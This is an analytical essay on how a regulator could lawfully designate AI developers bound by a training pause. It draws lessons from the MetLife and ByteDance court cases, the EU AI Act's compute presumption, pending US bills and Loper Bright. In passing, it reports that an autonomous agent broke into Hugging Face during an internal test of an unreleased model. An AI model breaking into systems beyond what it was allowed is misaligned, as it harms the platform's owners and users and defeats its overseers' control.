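# Naming AI developers bound by a pause: what the MetLife and ByteDance court cases require of a regulator

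## What designation is and how the two cases ended

Designation is a regulator's formal decision naming one company as subject to special legal duties. US financial regulators have used it on firms whose collapse could damage the wider economy, and the European Union uses it on large online platforms. A designated company can challenge the decision in court. MetLife, a US insurer, did so and won in 2016. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, lost in the EU in 2024 and appealed. Neither court considered how an official could lawfully name the artificial intelligence (AI) developers bound by a pause, meaning a legally binding halt to specified AI training or deployment. Anything the rulings imply for a pause is therefore an inference.

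### General rules and named companies

Most regulation works by general rule. A legislature or agency describes a class of companies or activities, and everyone who fits the description must comply, without an official having to pick them out. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, is an example. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and any developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish its plan for handling catastrophic risks. Each developer works out for itself whether it fits. It may challenge the law as a whole, or argue in an enforcement case that it falls below a threshold, but it has no individual decision to challenge.

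To designate a company, an official examines it individually and issues a decision naming it, and the special duties follow. The company can then sue over its own facts. Those facts can be narrow, as in a recent dispute under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on how online platforms handle content and risk. The European Commission (the EU's executive body, hereafter the Commission) can designate a platform with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, which brings additional obligations. Technius, which runs the site Stripchat, reported about 31 million, but the Commission put the figure at about 62 million and designated the site. The Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Technius had discounted its total by 49% for visitors who looked at one page and left. That discount accounts for nearly the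 whole gap. In October 2026 the EU's General Court held that the Commission could refuse the discount so long as it gave sufficient reasons.

A pause could either set a general rule or name the developers it binds. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, sets a general rule. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version would cover any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system until a new federal department was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place. No official would need to name individual developers. The drawback is that a computing threshold covers every developer above it, whatever its models can do.

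Naming companies is hard to avoid when a pause depends on an event at one of them. Suppose a regulator makes a threshold finding, meaning it finds that one developer's model has reached a stated level of dangerous capability. That is a reason to halt that developer, but it isn't evidence about anyone else's model. Yet the case for a wider pause is that rivals with similar staff, chips and methods may get there soon, and that a developer halted alone would only lose its lead to them. Somebody has to decide which rivals the pause should cover. If the law bound developers "near the frontier" without saying which ones they were, each company would have to guess whether it was included. If the regulator published a list, it would in effect have made an individual decision about every company on it, and each could object that its own model had not crossed the threshold. Designation is the step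 at which the official answers that objection with evidence about each company.

### Powers to halt AI development in early December 2026

US federal policy still rests largely on voluntary commitments, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, credits the accord with advocating steps similar to one Anthropic had already taken, which was to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release, according to The Standard. The state laws that Broadband Breakfast describes cover disclosure and incident reports, and Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028.

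Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that the Trump administration nonetheless forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. None of the pending bills was in force at the time, and the suspension left no settled test by which other developers could tell whether the government might suspend their models too.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further on paper. Article 52 lets the Commission designate a single general-purpose model as presenting systemic risk, and Article 93 lets it request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Those powers concern models that companies place on the EU market. Neither article provides for halting several developers because one has crossed a threshold.

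The bill in Congress that comes closest to creating a pause power is the bipartisan FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", in the words of WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, a provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, while a final order would generally last up to 90 days and the secretary could renew it. The Attorney General could enforce orders in the federal district court in Washington, and civil penalties could reach $10 million per violation per day. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors,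 outlined revisions that would also let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, but the full text of the revisions had not appeared by the end of that month.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that companies would report serious incidents within 15 days and that the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and, where an operator offers the system to others, brought in at least $500 million in the previous year. The sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach that prompted it, in which an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On its face, the power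 would not have covered that breach, which began inside an internal test of an unreleased model, because the bill counts only incidents outside structured testing and only systems offered to third parties.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would let federal authorities block the release of models posing catastrophic risks. Yeni Şafak reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Amodei asked for more in his essay of 30 November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles. Two of them would let authorities block training as well as release, one when testing shows an unacceptable risk to society and the other when a model reaches a given capability level without matching safeguards. His proposals cover companies at or near the frontier. He does not want a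 general halt, and calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Casar answered the same day that the country needs a ban.

These proposals, as summarized, leave the same gap. None expressly provides for a regulator to name other developers after finding that one has crossed a threshold. Their emergency powers apply to the company whose own conduct, incident or model creates the danger. To halt a second developer under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would apparently have to show that the second developer's own actions presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and being six months behind a rival that has crossed a threshold may not be enough. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would cover every developer, but through a general rule, and its pause would begin with the law rather than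 with a finding about any model.

That could change, because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to be more willing to legislate than the current Congress, where AI bills have largely stalled. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say it is still unclear what form any such effort would take.

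### What each court had to decide

If Congress did create such a power, companies named under it would probably sue. U.S. courts usually apply arbitrary-and-capricious review, checking whether the agency considered the relevant factors and gave a reasoned explanation. The judge works from the record, meaning the evidence and arguments the regulator had when it decided, and does not ask whether she would have reached the same result. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Judge Rosemary Collyer (2016) called the standard "highly deferential", quoting earlier case law, but added that it is "not toothless". An agency may not, for instance, quietly abandon a policy that is still on its books. The statute in that case allowed the court only to dismiss the company's action or to direct the regulator to rescind the designation.

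In the EU, the company brings an action for annulment before the General Court in Luxembourg. If the action succeeds, the court annuls the decision, and the institution that took it must fill any resulting legal gap. The loser may appeal to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, but only on points of law (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2024)). In ByteDance's appeal, the Commission has argued that the company is in effect asking the judges to replace the General Court's reading of the facts with ByteDance's own, which an appeal does not allow.

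In the American case, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (the Council), which has powers under the Dodd-Frank Act, the US law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, designated MetLife on 18 December 2014 by nine votes to one. It concluded that if MetLife ever fell into serious financial distress, the damage could threaten the country's financial stability, though it did not claim that the insurer was in trouble. Designation placed the company under the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, with stricter requirements on capital, liquidity, risk management and planning for its own failure, although the Federal Reserve had not yet written the specific standards for insurers. MetLife sued in January 2015. On 30 March 2016 the trial judge, Collyer, ordered the designation rescinded, holding that the Council had departed from its own published guidance without saying so and had refused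 to consider cost. She also held that MetLife was eligible for designation, and so, as the law firm Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC's "Too-Big-to-Fail" Designation* (2016) pointed out, the Council might have tried again with a better analysis. The government announced an appeal that April and dropped it in January 2018. The ruling stands, but no higher court has reviewed its reasoning.

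On 5 September 2023 the European Commission designated ByteDance as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law on competition in digital services. A gatekeeper is a company whose platform business users depend on to reach customers. The designation was based on TikTok's status as a social network, one of the types of digital service that the DMA calls core platform services. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft were designated the same day. According to The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe's top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026), gatekeepers' duties include making their services work with those of competitors and limits on favouring their own products and combining users' data across services, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat breaches. ByteDance sued in November 2023. The General Court dismissed the action on 17 July 2024, finding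 that the company's arguments were not substantiated enough to overturn the presumption, based on its size, that it was a gatekeeper. ByteDance appealed that September, and the Court of Justice heard the case on 12 May 2026.

No judgment in ByteDance's appeal had come to light by early December 2026. On 15 October Advocate General Andrea Biondi, whose office advises the court's judges, recommended that ByteDance lose. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*, the judges follow such opinions in around four out of five cases, and a ruling was expected "in the coming months". Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, notes that the court asked Biondi to address only two parts of ByteDance's first ground of appeal, together with a request from the Commission, so three parts of the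 company's case have no opinion. The General Court's ruling is good law for now, but the appeal could still change it.

### Limits of the comparison

After designation, MetLife kept selling insurance and TikTok kept running, though each company took on supervision or rules of conduct. A pause stops part of the business, because a developer bound by one cannot train or release the models it covers, whatever precautions it offers to take. Judges may well look harder at a decision with that effect, though neither ruling indicates how much harder. A pause can also be shorter than a designation, which is a reason for less scrutiny. A 90-day order of the kind in the FRONTIER Act ends unless the secretary renews it, while ByteDance has been a gatekeeper since 2023.

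A regulator would also have less access to evidence about AI models. The Council's first screening of companies used only public and regulatory sources, which contain plenty of information about financial firms. In ByteDance's case, both sides accepted that the company met the DMA's numerical thresholds for market value and users, so they could argue about what the numbers meant. But knowledge of what an AI model can do rests mostly with its developer, which runs internal tests on systems that may never be released, like the model behind the Hugging Face breach. Audits and resident evaluators would give regulators more of this information, but more about some developers than others. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, interprets the bill as requiring continuing outside assessment only of developers with revenue above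 $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. An official could therefore know least about a smaller laboratory close behind the leaders, even when that is the one the official most needs to judge. The Stripchat dispute was over a count of visitors, and disputes over what a model can do could be harder to settle.

The facts behind a designation would also change faster for AI developers. The Council told MetLife in July 2013 that it was under consideration and designated it 17 months later. The delay did little harm because a large insurer's balance sheet changes slowly. One of the DMA's tests is whether a platform has kept its user numbers up over several years, but AI developers have no comparable period of stable facts. Amodei's proposed brake on AI systems improving their own successors is a wait of 60 to 90 days after a large gain in capability, which would make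 little sense if new models arrived years apart. If a regulator found in March that a rival was just behind the leader, the rival might have overtaken the leader or dropped out of the race by September, and a US court would still review the decision on the March record.

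## Writing the legal test and defining who is named

A law that lets an official name AI developers must state what qualifies a company to be named and which side has to prove it. Dodd-Frank and the DMA do this differently. The Council had to show how trouble at MetLife could hurt the wider economy. The Commission needed only to establish that ByteDance had reached certain numerical thresholds, and ByteDance then had to show why it should not be named despite reaching them. Legislators wrote neither test with AI developers in mind.

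### Listed factors, with the burden on the regulator

Section 113 of Dodd-Frank, as Collyer's opinion describes it, sets a two-stage test. The company must first be eligible, which for an American firm means that it is mainly a financial business. The Council must then find that the company meets either of two standards. Under the distress standard, "material financial distress" at the company could threaten the financial stability of the United States. Under the activities standard, the nature, size or interconnectedness of what the company does could pose that threat even if the company is not in distress. The Council relied only on the distress standard against MetLife, so it had to explain how the insurer's troubles would spread.

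The Council must consider ten factors. Five concern the company's finances: its leverage, off-balance-sheet exposures, financial assets, liabilities (including short-term funding), and how far it manages assets for other people instead of owning them. Four concern its place in the economy: its dealings with other large financial firms, its importance as a lender to households, businesses and governments, its importance to low-income and minority communities, and the scale and mix of its activities. The tenth is how far other agencies already regulate the company. The Council can also consider any other risk-related factor it thinks appropriate.

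Congress gave these factors no weights and set no figure at which a company qualifies. The Council used figures only to choose which companies to examine. Its guidance described a first stage that applied uniform thresholds for size, leverage and similar measures to a broad group of firms, and those that exceeded them became candidates for examination.

An open list of factors lets a regulator reach a company that a formula would have missed, which is useful when the danger is new. But the process is slow, and the Council took 17 months to evaluate MetLife, which submitted more than 21,000 pages. Because a US court checks whether the agency considered the relevant factors, each factor that Congress lists is another one the company can accuse the agency of neglecting.

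A pause law on this pattern might require the official to consider a developer's computing capacity, the results of its recent models, its safeguards, and how quickly it has caught up with the leader in the past. The official would then have to find that the developer's continued work could bring it to the dangerous level within a stated period. The activities standard looks like the closer model for that finding, because a rival close behind the leader is a concern even if nothing has gone wrong at the rival. But the official would need evidence on each factor for each company, much of it held by the developers, and might have only weeks to gather it.

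### Numbers that shift the burden to the company

Article 3 of the DMA uses a rebuttable presumption, which treats a company as meeting the legal test once it reaches set numbers, unless the company shows otherwise. The EU General Court's *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission* (2024) describes three requirements, all of which a gatekeeper must meet. The figures appear only in the presumptions attached to these requirements.

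| Requirement | Figures that trigger the presumption |
|---|---|
| A significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same core platform service in at least three member states |
| A core platform service that is an important gateway for business users to reach end users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
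| An entrenched and durable position, or one that is foreseeable in the near future | The same user numbers in each of the last three financial years |

The company notifies the Commission and may argue with the notification that, exceptionally, it does not meet the requirements despite meeting the numerical thresholds. The Commission can reject weak arguments at once, or open a market investigation, which is a longer inquiry, if the arguments are strong enough. The company carries the burden of proof, and its arguments must call the presumption into question with "a high degree of plausibility".

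ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023. The Commission gave its preliminary views on 26 July, ByteDance replied a week later, and the Commission designated the company on 5 September, about nine weeks after the notification. TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022, far above the minimum.

The market-value and turnover figures are alternatives, and ByteDance reached only the first, as its EU turnover was under €7.5 billion in all three years. The Commission treated the low turnover as irrelevant, reasoning that one figure was enough. The EU General Court held that this was an error of law. Low turnover could not rebut the presumption by itself, but together with other evidence it might have helped to show that the company had only a limited presence in the EU. The court upheld the designation because ByteDance's other arguments had failed and the mistake could not have changed the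 outcome. If a pause law gave two alternative figures, such as one for training computation and one for spending, an official would be wise to consider a developer's evidence about the figure it had not reached.

A company can also meet a numerical threshold when it should not be named. Apple told the Commission that iMessage, its messaging service, met the DMA's thresholds but was not an important gateway. The Commission found the argument strong enough to investigate, and after five months it decided not to designate Apple for iMessage. Apple had no DMA duties for the service in the meantime, as the EU General Court's *Apple Inc. v European Commission* (2026) confirms. A pause law would have to say what happens during such an inquiry. If the developer can keep training, it might reach the dangerous level before the inquiry ends. If it has to stop, it could lose five months of training even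 though it should not have been named.

Numerical thresholds can also wrongly exclude companies that fall just below them. The DMA lets the Commission designate a company that meets the requirements without reaching all the thresholds, but only after a market investigation, which is slower than designation based on the numbers.

A US drafter who wanted this design would have to write it into the statute. In formal agency hearings, the Administrative Procedure Act puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an order, unless another statute provides otherwise. An official who required developers above a set threshold to justify themselves, without a statute saying so, would have a weak legal basis.

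### The AI Act's presumption for large models

EU law already applies a presumption of this kind to AI. Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* classifies a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks, as presenting systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than a set amount of computation. *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a guide by the law firm Steptoe, gives the amount as 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also classify a model this way without relying on that figure, by deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

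Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a copy of the Act's explanatory text, explains that the deadline is early because a large training run takes considerable planning and the developer allocates the computing in advance. With its notification, the developer may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" against the classification, a phrase the DMA also uses (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway. A designated developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, but it has to wait six months and bring new evidence, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

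As of early December 2026, no published decision had come to light that designates a model under Article 52 or rules on a developer's rebuttal. Because Article 52 uses the same phrase as the DMA, the Commission may well argue that a developer must meet the standard the General Court applied to ByteDance, but no court has ruled on that.

Parts of this procedure would suit a pause better than the DMA's would. It has no three-year look-back, and its duty to notify in advance could let an official learn of a large training run before it finished. The six-month wait would not work, because a 90-day order like the one in the FRONTIER Act might lapse before the developer could ask for reconsideration.

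The AI Act's scope is a more serious limit. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A pause on training would be aimed largely at those models. The Act also lets a developer keep training a model that the law presumes to be risky while it meets duties such as reporting serious incidents. A judge might accept a rough measure as the trigger for reports but want one closer to the actual danger before a company has to stop work.

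How a drafter uses a number therefore matters as much as where she sets it. A number can be the whole test, as in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It can be a screen that selects companies for examination, as it was at the Council. Or it can be a presumption, which gives the official a lawful starting point on the first day and lets the developer rebut it. The presumption looks the most practical for a pause that has to begin within weeks of a threshold finding. The test would also need a second way to name developers below the figure, since a laboratory with better methods might match the leader with less computation.

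The legislature also has to decide who can change the computing threshold. Under the explanatory text of the AI Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the threshold should change as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient, and the Commission should supplement it with benchmarks of what models can do. Steptoe notes that the Commission can update the Act's thresholds itself. A threshold fixed in an American statute would stay the same until Congress passed a new law.

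### Vague words after Loper Bright

Many proposals for AI rules use words like "frontier" that have no settled legal meaning. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, courts had to accept an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous word in a statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can consider the agency's view, but they don't have to follow it.

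Suppose Congress let the commerce secretary name developers "at or near the frontier" without defining the phrase, and the secretary named a company whose best model was six months behind the leader's. Before *Loper Bright*, the government could have argued that "near" was ambiguous and that a reasonable reading covered a six-month gap. Now the judge would decide what "near" means, and might settle on three months, or on a measure of capability instead of time. The secretary would not learn the answer until the court ruled, when the pause could be half over.

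After *Loper Bright*, courts still review an agency's findings of fact deferentially. If the statute defined the frontier as a stated level of performance on stated tests, a dispute over whether a developer had reached it would be mainly about evidence, where the official has the advantage. Without that definition, the same dispute would be partly about law. US drafters therefore have a reason to prefer numbers and definitions, even if they find them crude.

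Congress can also let the agency write the definition. The Supreme Court recognised in *Loper Bright* that a statute may authorise an agency to give meaning to a particular term, or may use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A court then determines the outer limits of that power and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. Section 113 uses such language in its catch-all, which covers any other risk-related factors the Council "deems appropriate". A pause law could direct the secretary to define "frontier developer" by rule and to revise the definition every year. The rule would have to be in place before an emergency, because the secretary would not have time to write one during a crisis.

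Collyer decided the MetLife case eight years before *Loper Bright*, when *Chevron* was still law. Her ruling that MetLife was eligible for designation seems likely to survive *Loper Bright*, because she relied mainly on the wording of the statute and earlier decisions about the ordinary meaning of its terms. She also observed that the statute's central phrase, about a possible threat to US financial stability, could have many meanings, and the Council had interpreted it in published guidance. That ambiguity matters more now because, if Congress used a similar phrase in a pause law without clearly letting the agency define it, a judge could replace the agency's interpretation with her own.

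### Business and resources abroad

MetLife and ByteDance each argued that part of their business should not count because it was in another country. Both arguments failed, though the outcomes depended heavily on how the two laws were worded.

Dodd-Frank allows the Council to designate an American company only if it is "predominantly engaged" in financial activities. At least 85% of the company's consolidated revenue must come from activities that are financial in nature, or at least 85% of its consolidated assets must be "related to" such activities. MetLife argued that its foreign business was not financial in the legal sense, because the statutory definition of financial activities referred to insurance "in any State" and to investments made under "relevant State law". More than 30% of its assets and more than 25% of its revenue were outside the United States, so on that reading it fell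 short of 85% on both measures.

The Council replied that MetLife had certified in 2000, when it wanted to become a financial holding company, that the vast majority of its subsidiaries did financial business. In 2010 the Federal Reserve had also treated all the activities of American Life, an insurer MetLife was buying, as financial, although only 2% of its revenue came from the United States. Collyer ruled for the Council. She held that MetLife could not raise some of its arguments in court because it had not put them to the Council, and that they were wrong in any case. The foreign insurers were, "at a bare minimum", related to MetLife's financial activities, which was enough for the asset test.

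ByteDance told the EU General Court that its worldwide market value was a poor guide to its influence in Europe, because that value came mainly from China and TikTok's EU revenue was less than 5% of the group's total. The court rejected this argument. The DMA refers to a company's value without distinguishing where it arises, and the judges saw nothing to stop ByteDance from using money made in China to strengthen TikTok in Europe. ByteDance also suggested that cultural and regulatory barriers kept its Asian businesses out of the EU. The judges held that ByteDance had to prove those barriers stopped it from benefiting from its wealth in Europe, and that TikTok's rapid growth there suggested they had not.

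The reasoning suggests that a pause law could count a developer's worldwide computing and funds when judging how soon it might catch up. Chips in an overseas data centre can train a model as well as chips at home, just as money from China could pay for growth in Europe. A foreign developer might answer that export controls prevent it from turning its money into advanced chips. It would have to prove that under a presumption like the DMA's, while under a test like section 113's the official would probably have to address the point in the decision. The drafter should write "worldwide" into the law rather than leave a court to infer it. The General Court relied on the fact that the DMA set no geographical limit, and a statute that referred to computing "in the United States" would lead to a different result.

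Neither ruling settles how a regulator could reach a developer with no local business. MetLife was an American company with foreign subsidiaries, and Dodd-Frank has a separate provision for foreign financial companies. ByteDance is a Cayman Islands company established in China, but it served 125 million people in the EU, and the DMA counts users there. A laboratory that trained models abroad and released none of them locally would have no local users to count. A law against training would need some other connection to the country, such as an office, staff or computers there, and even then an order might be hard to enforce against the parts of the group abroad.

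If a pause named only the company that formally released the last model, the group could move the next training run to a sister company. Naming the parent and everything it controls would prevent this. Section 113 measures consolidated revenue and assets, so moving a business into a subsidiary does not take it out of the calculation. The Commission named ByteDance, and the court treated the name as covering the companies it controls directly or indirectly. The statute would still have to deal expressly with cloud providers that rent out the computers and investors with large minority stakes.

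### One product or several

The designation of ByteDance has two short operative articles. One names the company as a gatekeeper, and the other lists TikTok as the service that makes it one. The DMA's duties apply only to listed services. A pause would likewise need to name the developer and identify the models or training runs it had to stop, and identifying those could cause as many disputes as naming the developer.

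Apple disputed such a list, arguing that its separate app stores for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Apple TV were five services and that only the iPhone store was large enough to meet the DMA's thresholds. The Commission treated them as one service, and in July 2026 the EU General Court agreed. The Court found that users and developers went to all five stores for the same purpose, to buy and sell apps, and that differences in the devices or the range of apps did not change that. It added that the Commission could consider every relevant factor when deciding whether several services were really one, partly so that a company could not avoid the law by splitting a service up. Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reported that Apple had two months and ten days from notification to appeal on points of law.

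Yet the Commission had treated Apple's operating systems for different devices as separate services, and the court accepted that too. The results differed because the DMA defines the two kinds of service differently. It defines an operating system as software that controls the basic functions of particular hardware or software, so a different device can mean a different system. Its definition of an app store has no such link to the device.

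For a pause, the drafter faces the equivalent choice in defining a model. If the law defines a model as the product of one training run, each new version may be a new model, and a developer could argue that an order against version 5 left it free to train version 5.1. If the law defines a covered system by what it can do, successive versions with the same abilities look more like Apple's five stores. A definition by capability would be harder to evade, but also harder to apply to a model still in training, whose abilities nobody yet knows, so the drafter may need to cover both the system and any further training that starts from it.

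Later products are a related difficulty. Apple complained that the Commission's approach would automatically cover every future app store, including one for its Vision Pro headset. The EU General Court replied that the decision covered only the stores in Apple's notification, and that the Commission could amend it if the facts changed substantially. Amending the decision works for app stores because new ones appear only every few years. An official who had to amend a pause for each new model version could be doing so constantly, so it would be better to describe future versions in the original order.

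A company's own statements can decide these questions. The Commission supported its view of the app stores with Apple publications that presented them as a single service. In the dispute over Messenger, the messaging service linked to Facebook, it cited Meta's statements to investors about how Messenger could make money by itself. The EU General Court's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026) upheld the finding that Messenger was a distinct service, noting that most people used it through its own mobile app. If an AI developer advertises a new version as a leap beyond the old one, or tells investors it is level with the leader, a regulator will probably cite those words in a designation decision.

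Counting rules matter as much as definitions. Meta argued that the Commission should have counted only the Messenger users who did not also use Facebook. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the General Court held that the Commission was not required to do so. In September 2025 the General Court also ruled against Zalando, a German online fashion retailer that had challenged its designation under the Digital Services Act. Zalando sells its own stock and lets others sell on its site, and the relevant users under the Act were those who saw material from the other sellers. Zalando could not separate them from the rest of its more than 83 million users, so the Commission was entitled to count them all.

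Counting computation would raise the same problems. Two models often share a long first phase of training and diverge only at the end. The Messenger ruling gives some support for counting the shared phase towards both models, and the Zalando ruling for counting all of a developer's training computation if it kept no records showing which model used what. Both rulings concern people visiting websites, so they apply only by analogy, and a developer could fairly reply that the computation spent on a failed experiment is weak evidence about a model produced by a different one. A pause law would avoid much of this argument by stating how to count computation and requiring developers to keep the records.

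The date of the assessment can also change the answer. Meta restricted its Marketplace service in July 2023, five weeks before its designation, so that ordinary users could no longer post large numbers of listings. The Commission maintained that it needed to consider only the previous three financial years. The EU General Court held that this was right for the user figures, where the DMA sets that period, but wrong for the question of what kind of service Marketplace was, which depended on the facts on the day of the decision. The court annulled the Marketplace part of the designation because the Commission had used the wrong period and had not properly explained the effect of the changes. A pause law could use past training runs to trigger a presumption, but an official describing a developer's current system would have to look at it as it stood on the day of the decision. If the developer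 had removed a dangerous ability the week before, the official would have to consider the change.

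## Showing danger by the regulator's own published standard

Once the law defines who can be named, the official has to show that a particular company fits the definition. Regulators often publish guidance on how they will do this, and US courts hold them to it. In the MetLife case, Collyer held that the Council had abandoned two parts of its guidance while insisting that it had changed nothing. One covered how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, and the other how much damage that distress would have to cause. She wrote that either departure was enough to cancel the designation.

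### Vulnerability to distress

The Council issued the guidance in April 2012, after public comment, to explain how it would apply the ten factors in Dodd-Frank. It sorted them into six categories. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability (how easily other firms could take over a company's services) would help it judge how far a company's distress might spread. It would use the other three to "assess the vulnerability" of a company to distress: leverage, existing regulatory scrutiny, and liquidity risk and maturity mismatch (the danger that debts fall due before the company can turn its assets into cash).

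MetLife argued that the Council therefore had to consider how vulnerable the insurer was before asking how its distress would affect others. The Council refused, maintaining in its final decision that neither the statute nor the guidance required it to estimate the probability of distress, and that all six categories served to assess the effects of distress. It assumed that MetLife was already in distress and analysed the consequences.

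Collyer found this plainly inconsistent with the guidance, which gave the two groups of categories different purposes. The Council's lawyers argued that assessing a company's vulnerability was different from assessing how likely it was to fail. Collyer answered by quoting the Council's own description of heavily indebted, lightly supervised companies as "more likely to be more vulnerable to financial distress".

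In this part of the ruling, the judge objected only that the Council had published one interpretation of the statute and then dropped it without explanation. She did not hold that Dodd-Frank requires an estimate of the likelihood of distress, and she accepted that the Council had authority to interpret the statute. If the Council had announced in 2012 that it would assume distress and look only at the consequences, MetLife would have had to base its argument on the statute alone.

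### Changing a policy openly

The rule she applied comes from the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations*. For years the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, had not treated a single passing swear word as indecent. In 2004 it reversed that policy, and it later applied the new one to two awards shows on Fox. The Supreme Court upheld the change by five votes to four. It held that an agency changing its policy must show that it knows it is changing course, that the statute permits the new policy, and that it has good reasons for it. The agency does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The FCC met the first requirement by openly acknowledging that it was breaking new ground.

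An agency sometimes owes a fuller explanation for a policy change, such as when the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict the old ones or when companies have relied heavily on the old policy. MetLife had relied on the 2012 guidance for years, including in several submissions to the Council, before it learned that the Council read it differently.

The Council could not use the *Fox* rule because it denied having changed anything. At a hearing in February 2016, its lawyer told Judge Collyer that its position had been consistent throughout, then argued that it had explained any change by saying that MetLife's approach would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" threshold. Collyer held that this argument came too late, because US courts judge an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time, not on reasons its lawyers supply later. She held that it also failed because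 the quoted phrase came from a passage about what the statute required, in which the Council still maintained that it had been right all along.

The Council might have avoided the problem with a short passage in its decision, stating that it was changing the policy to the extent its approach differed from the 2012 guidance, and explaining why estimates of likelihood were unhelpful. An official who names an AI developer can include the same kind of passage whenever a decision comes close to departing from the published guidance, though the reasons given still have to be good.

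The Supreme Court returned to the subject in 2025, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had told makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids what scientific evidence it would look for, and later rejected applications that lacked strong studies comparing their products with tobacco-flavoured ones. A federal appeals court held that the agency had changed its requirements after the companies applied. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed on the scientific evidence, because the FDA had never committed itself to accepting weaker studies. The ruling helps a regulator whose methods are still developing, provided its guidance leaves room for them to change.

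### Exposures and projected losses

The Council's second departure from its guidance concerned what counts as a threat. The guidance defined a threat to US financial stability as an impairment of financial markets "sufficiently severe to inflict significant damage on the broader economy". It also described three channels through which one company's distress could reach others, and the Council relied on two of them against MetLife. Under the exposure channel, firms that had lent to MetLife or invested in it would lose money. Under the asset liquidation channel, MetLife would have to sell assets quickly, which would lower their price and hurt other holders.

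To assess the exposure channel, the Council added up what other firms had at risk. Investors held $30.6 billion of securities backed by MetLife's funding agreements, contracts under which an insurer takes in a lump sum and repays it with interest. The Council wrote that if MetLife got into distress, those investors "could sustain losses". Collyer listed 16 passages in the decision that used this phrase or "could suffer losses", and complained that they gave no figures for the losses.

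The Council also did not subtract collateral, the assets a lender can seize if a borrower fails to pay, from its exposure totals. MetLife objected that collateral should reduce the exposures by $48.7 billion. The Council replied that collateral moves the danger instead of removing it, because lenders who seize assets and sell them all at once push prices down for others. The judge reasoned that, if so, the threat would seem to come from asset sales and not from exposures. The Council had counted both channels without estimating the damage through either.

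The Council had also declined to reduce the totals by the share that lenders usually recover when a company fails because, it said, the totals measured how connected MetLife was to other firms, not expected losses. The judge's main objection was that the Council had never projected how large the losses would be, which institutions would have to react to them, or how the market would destabilise as a result. "Predictive judgment must be based on reasoned predictions," she wrote.

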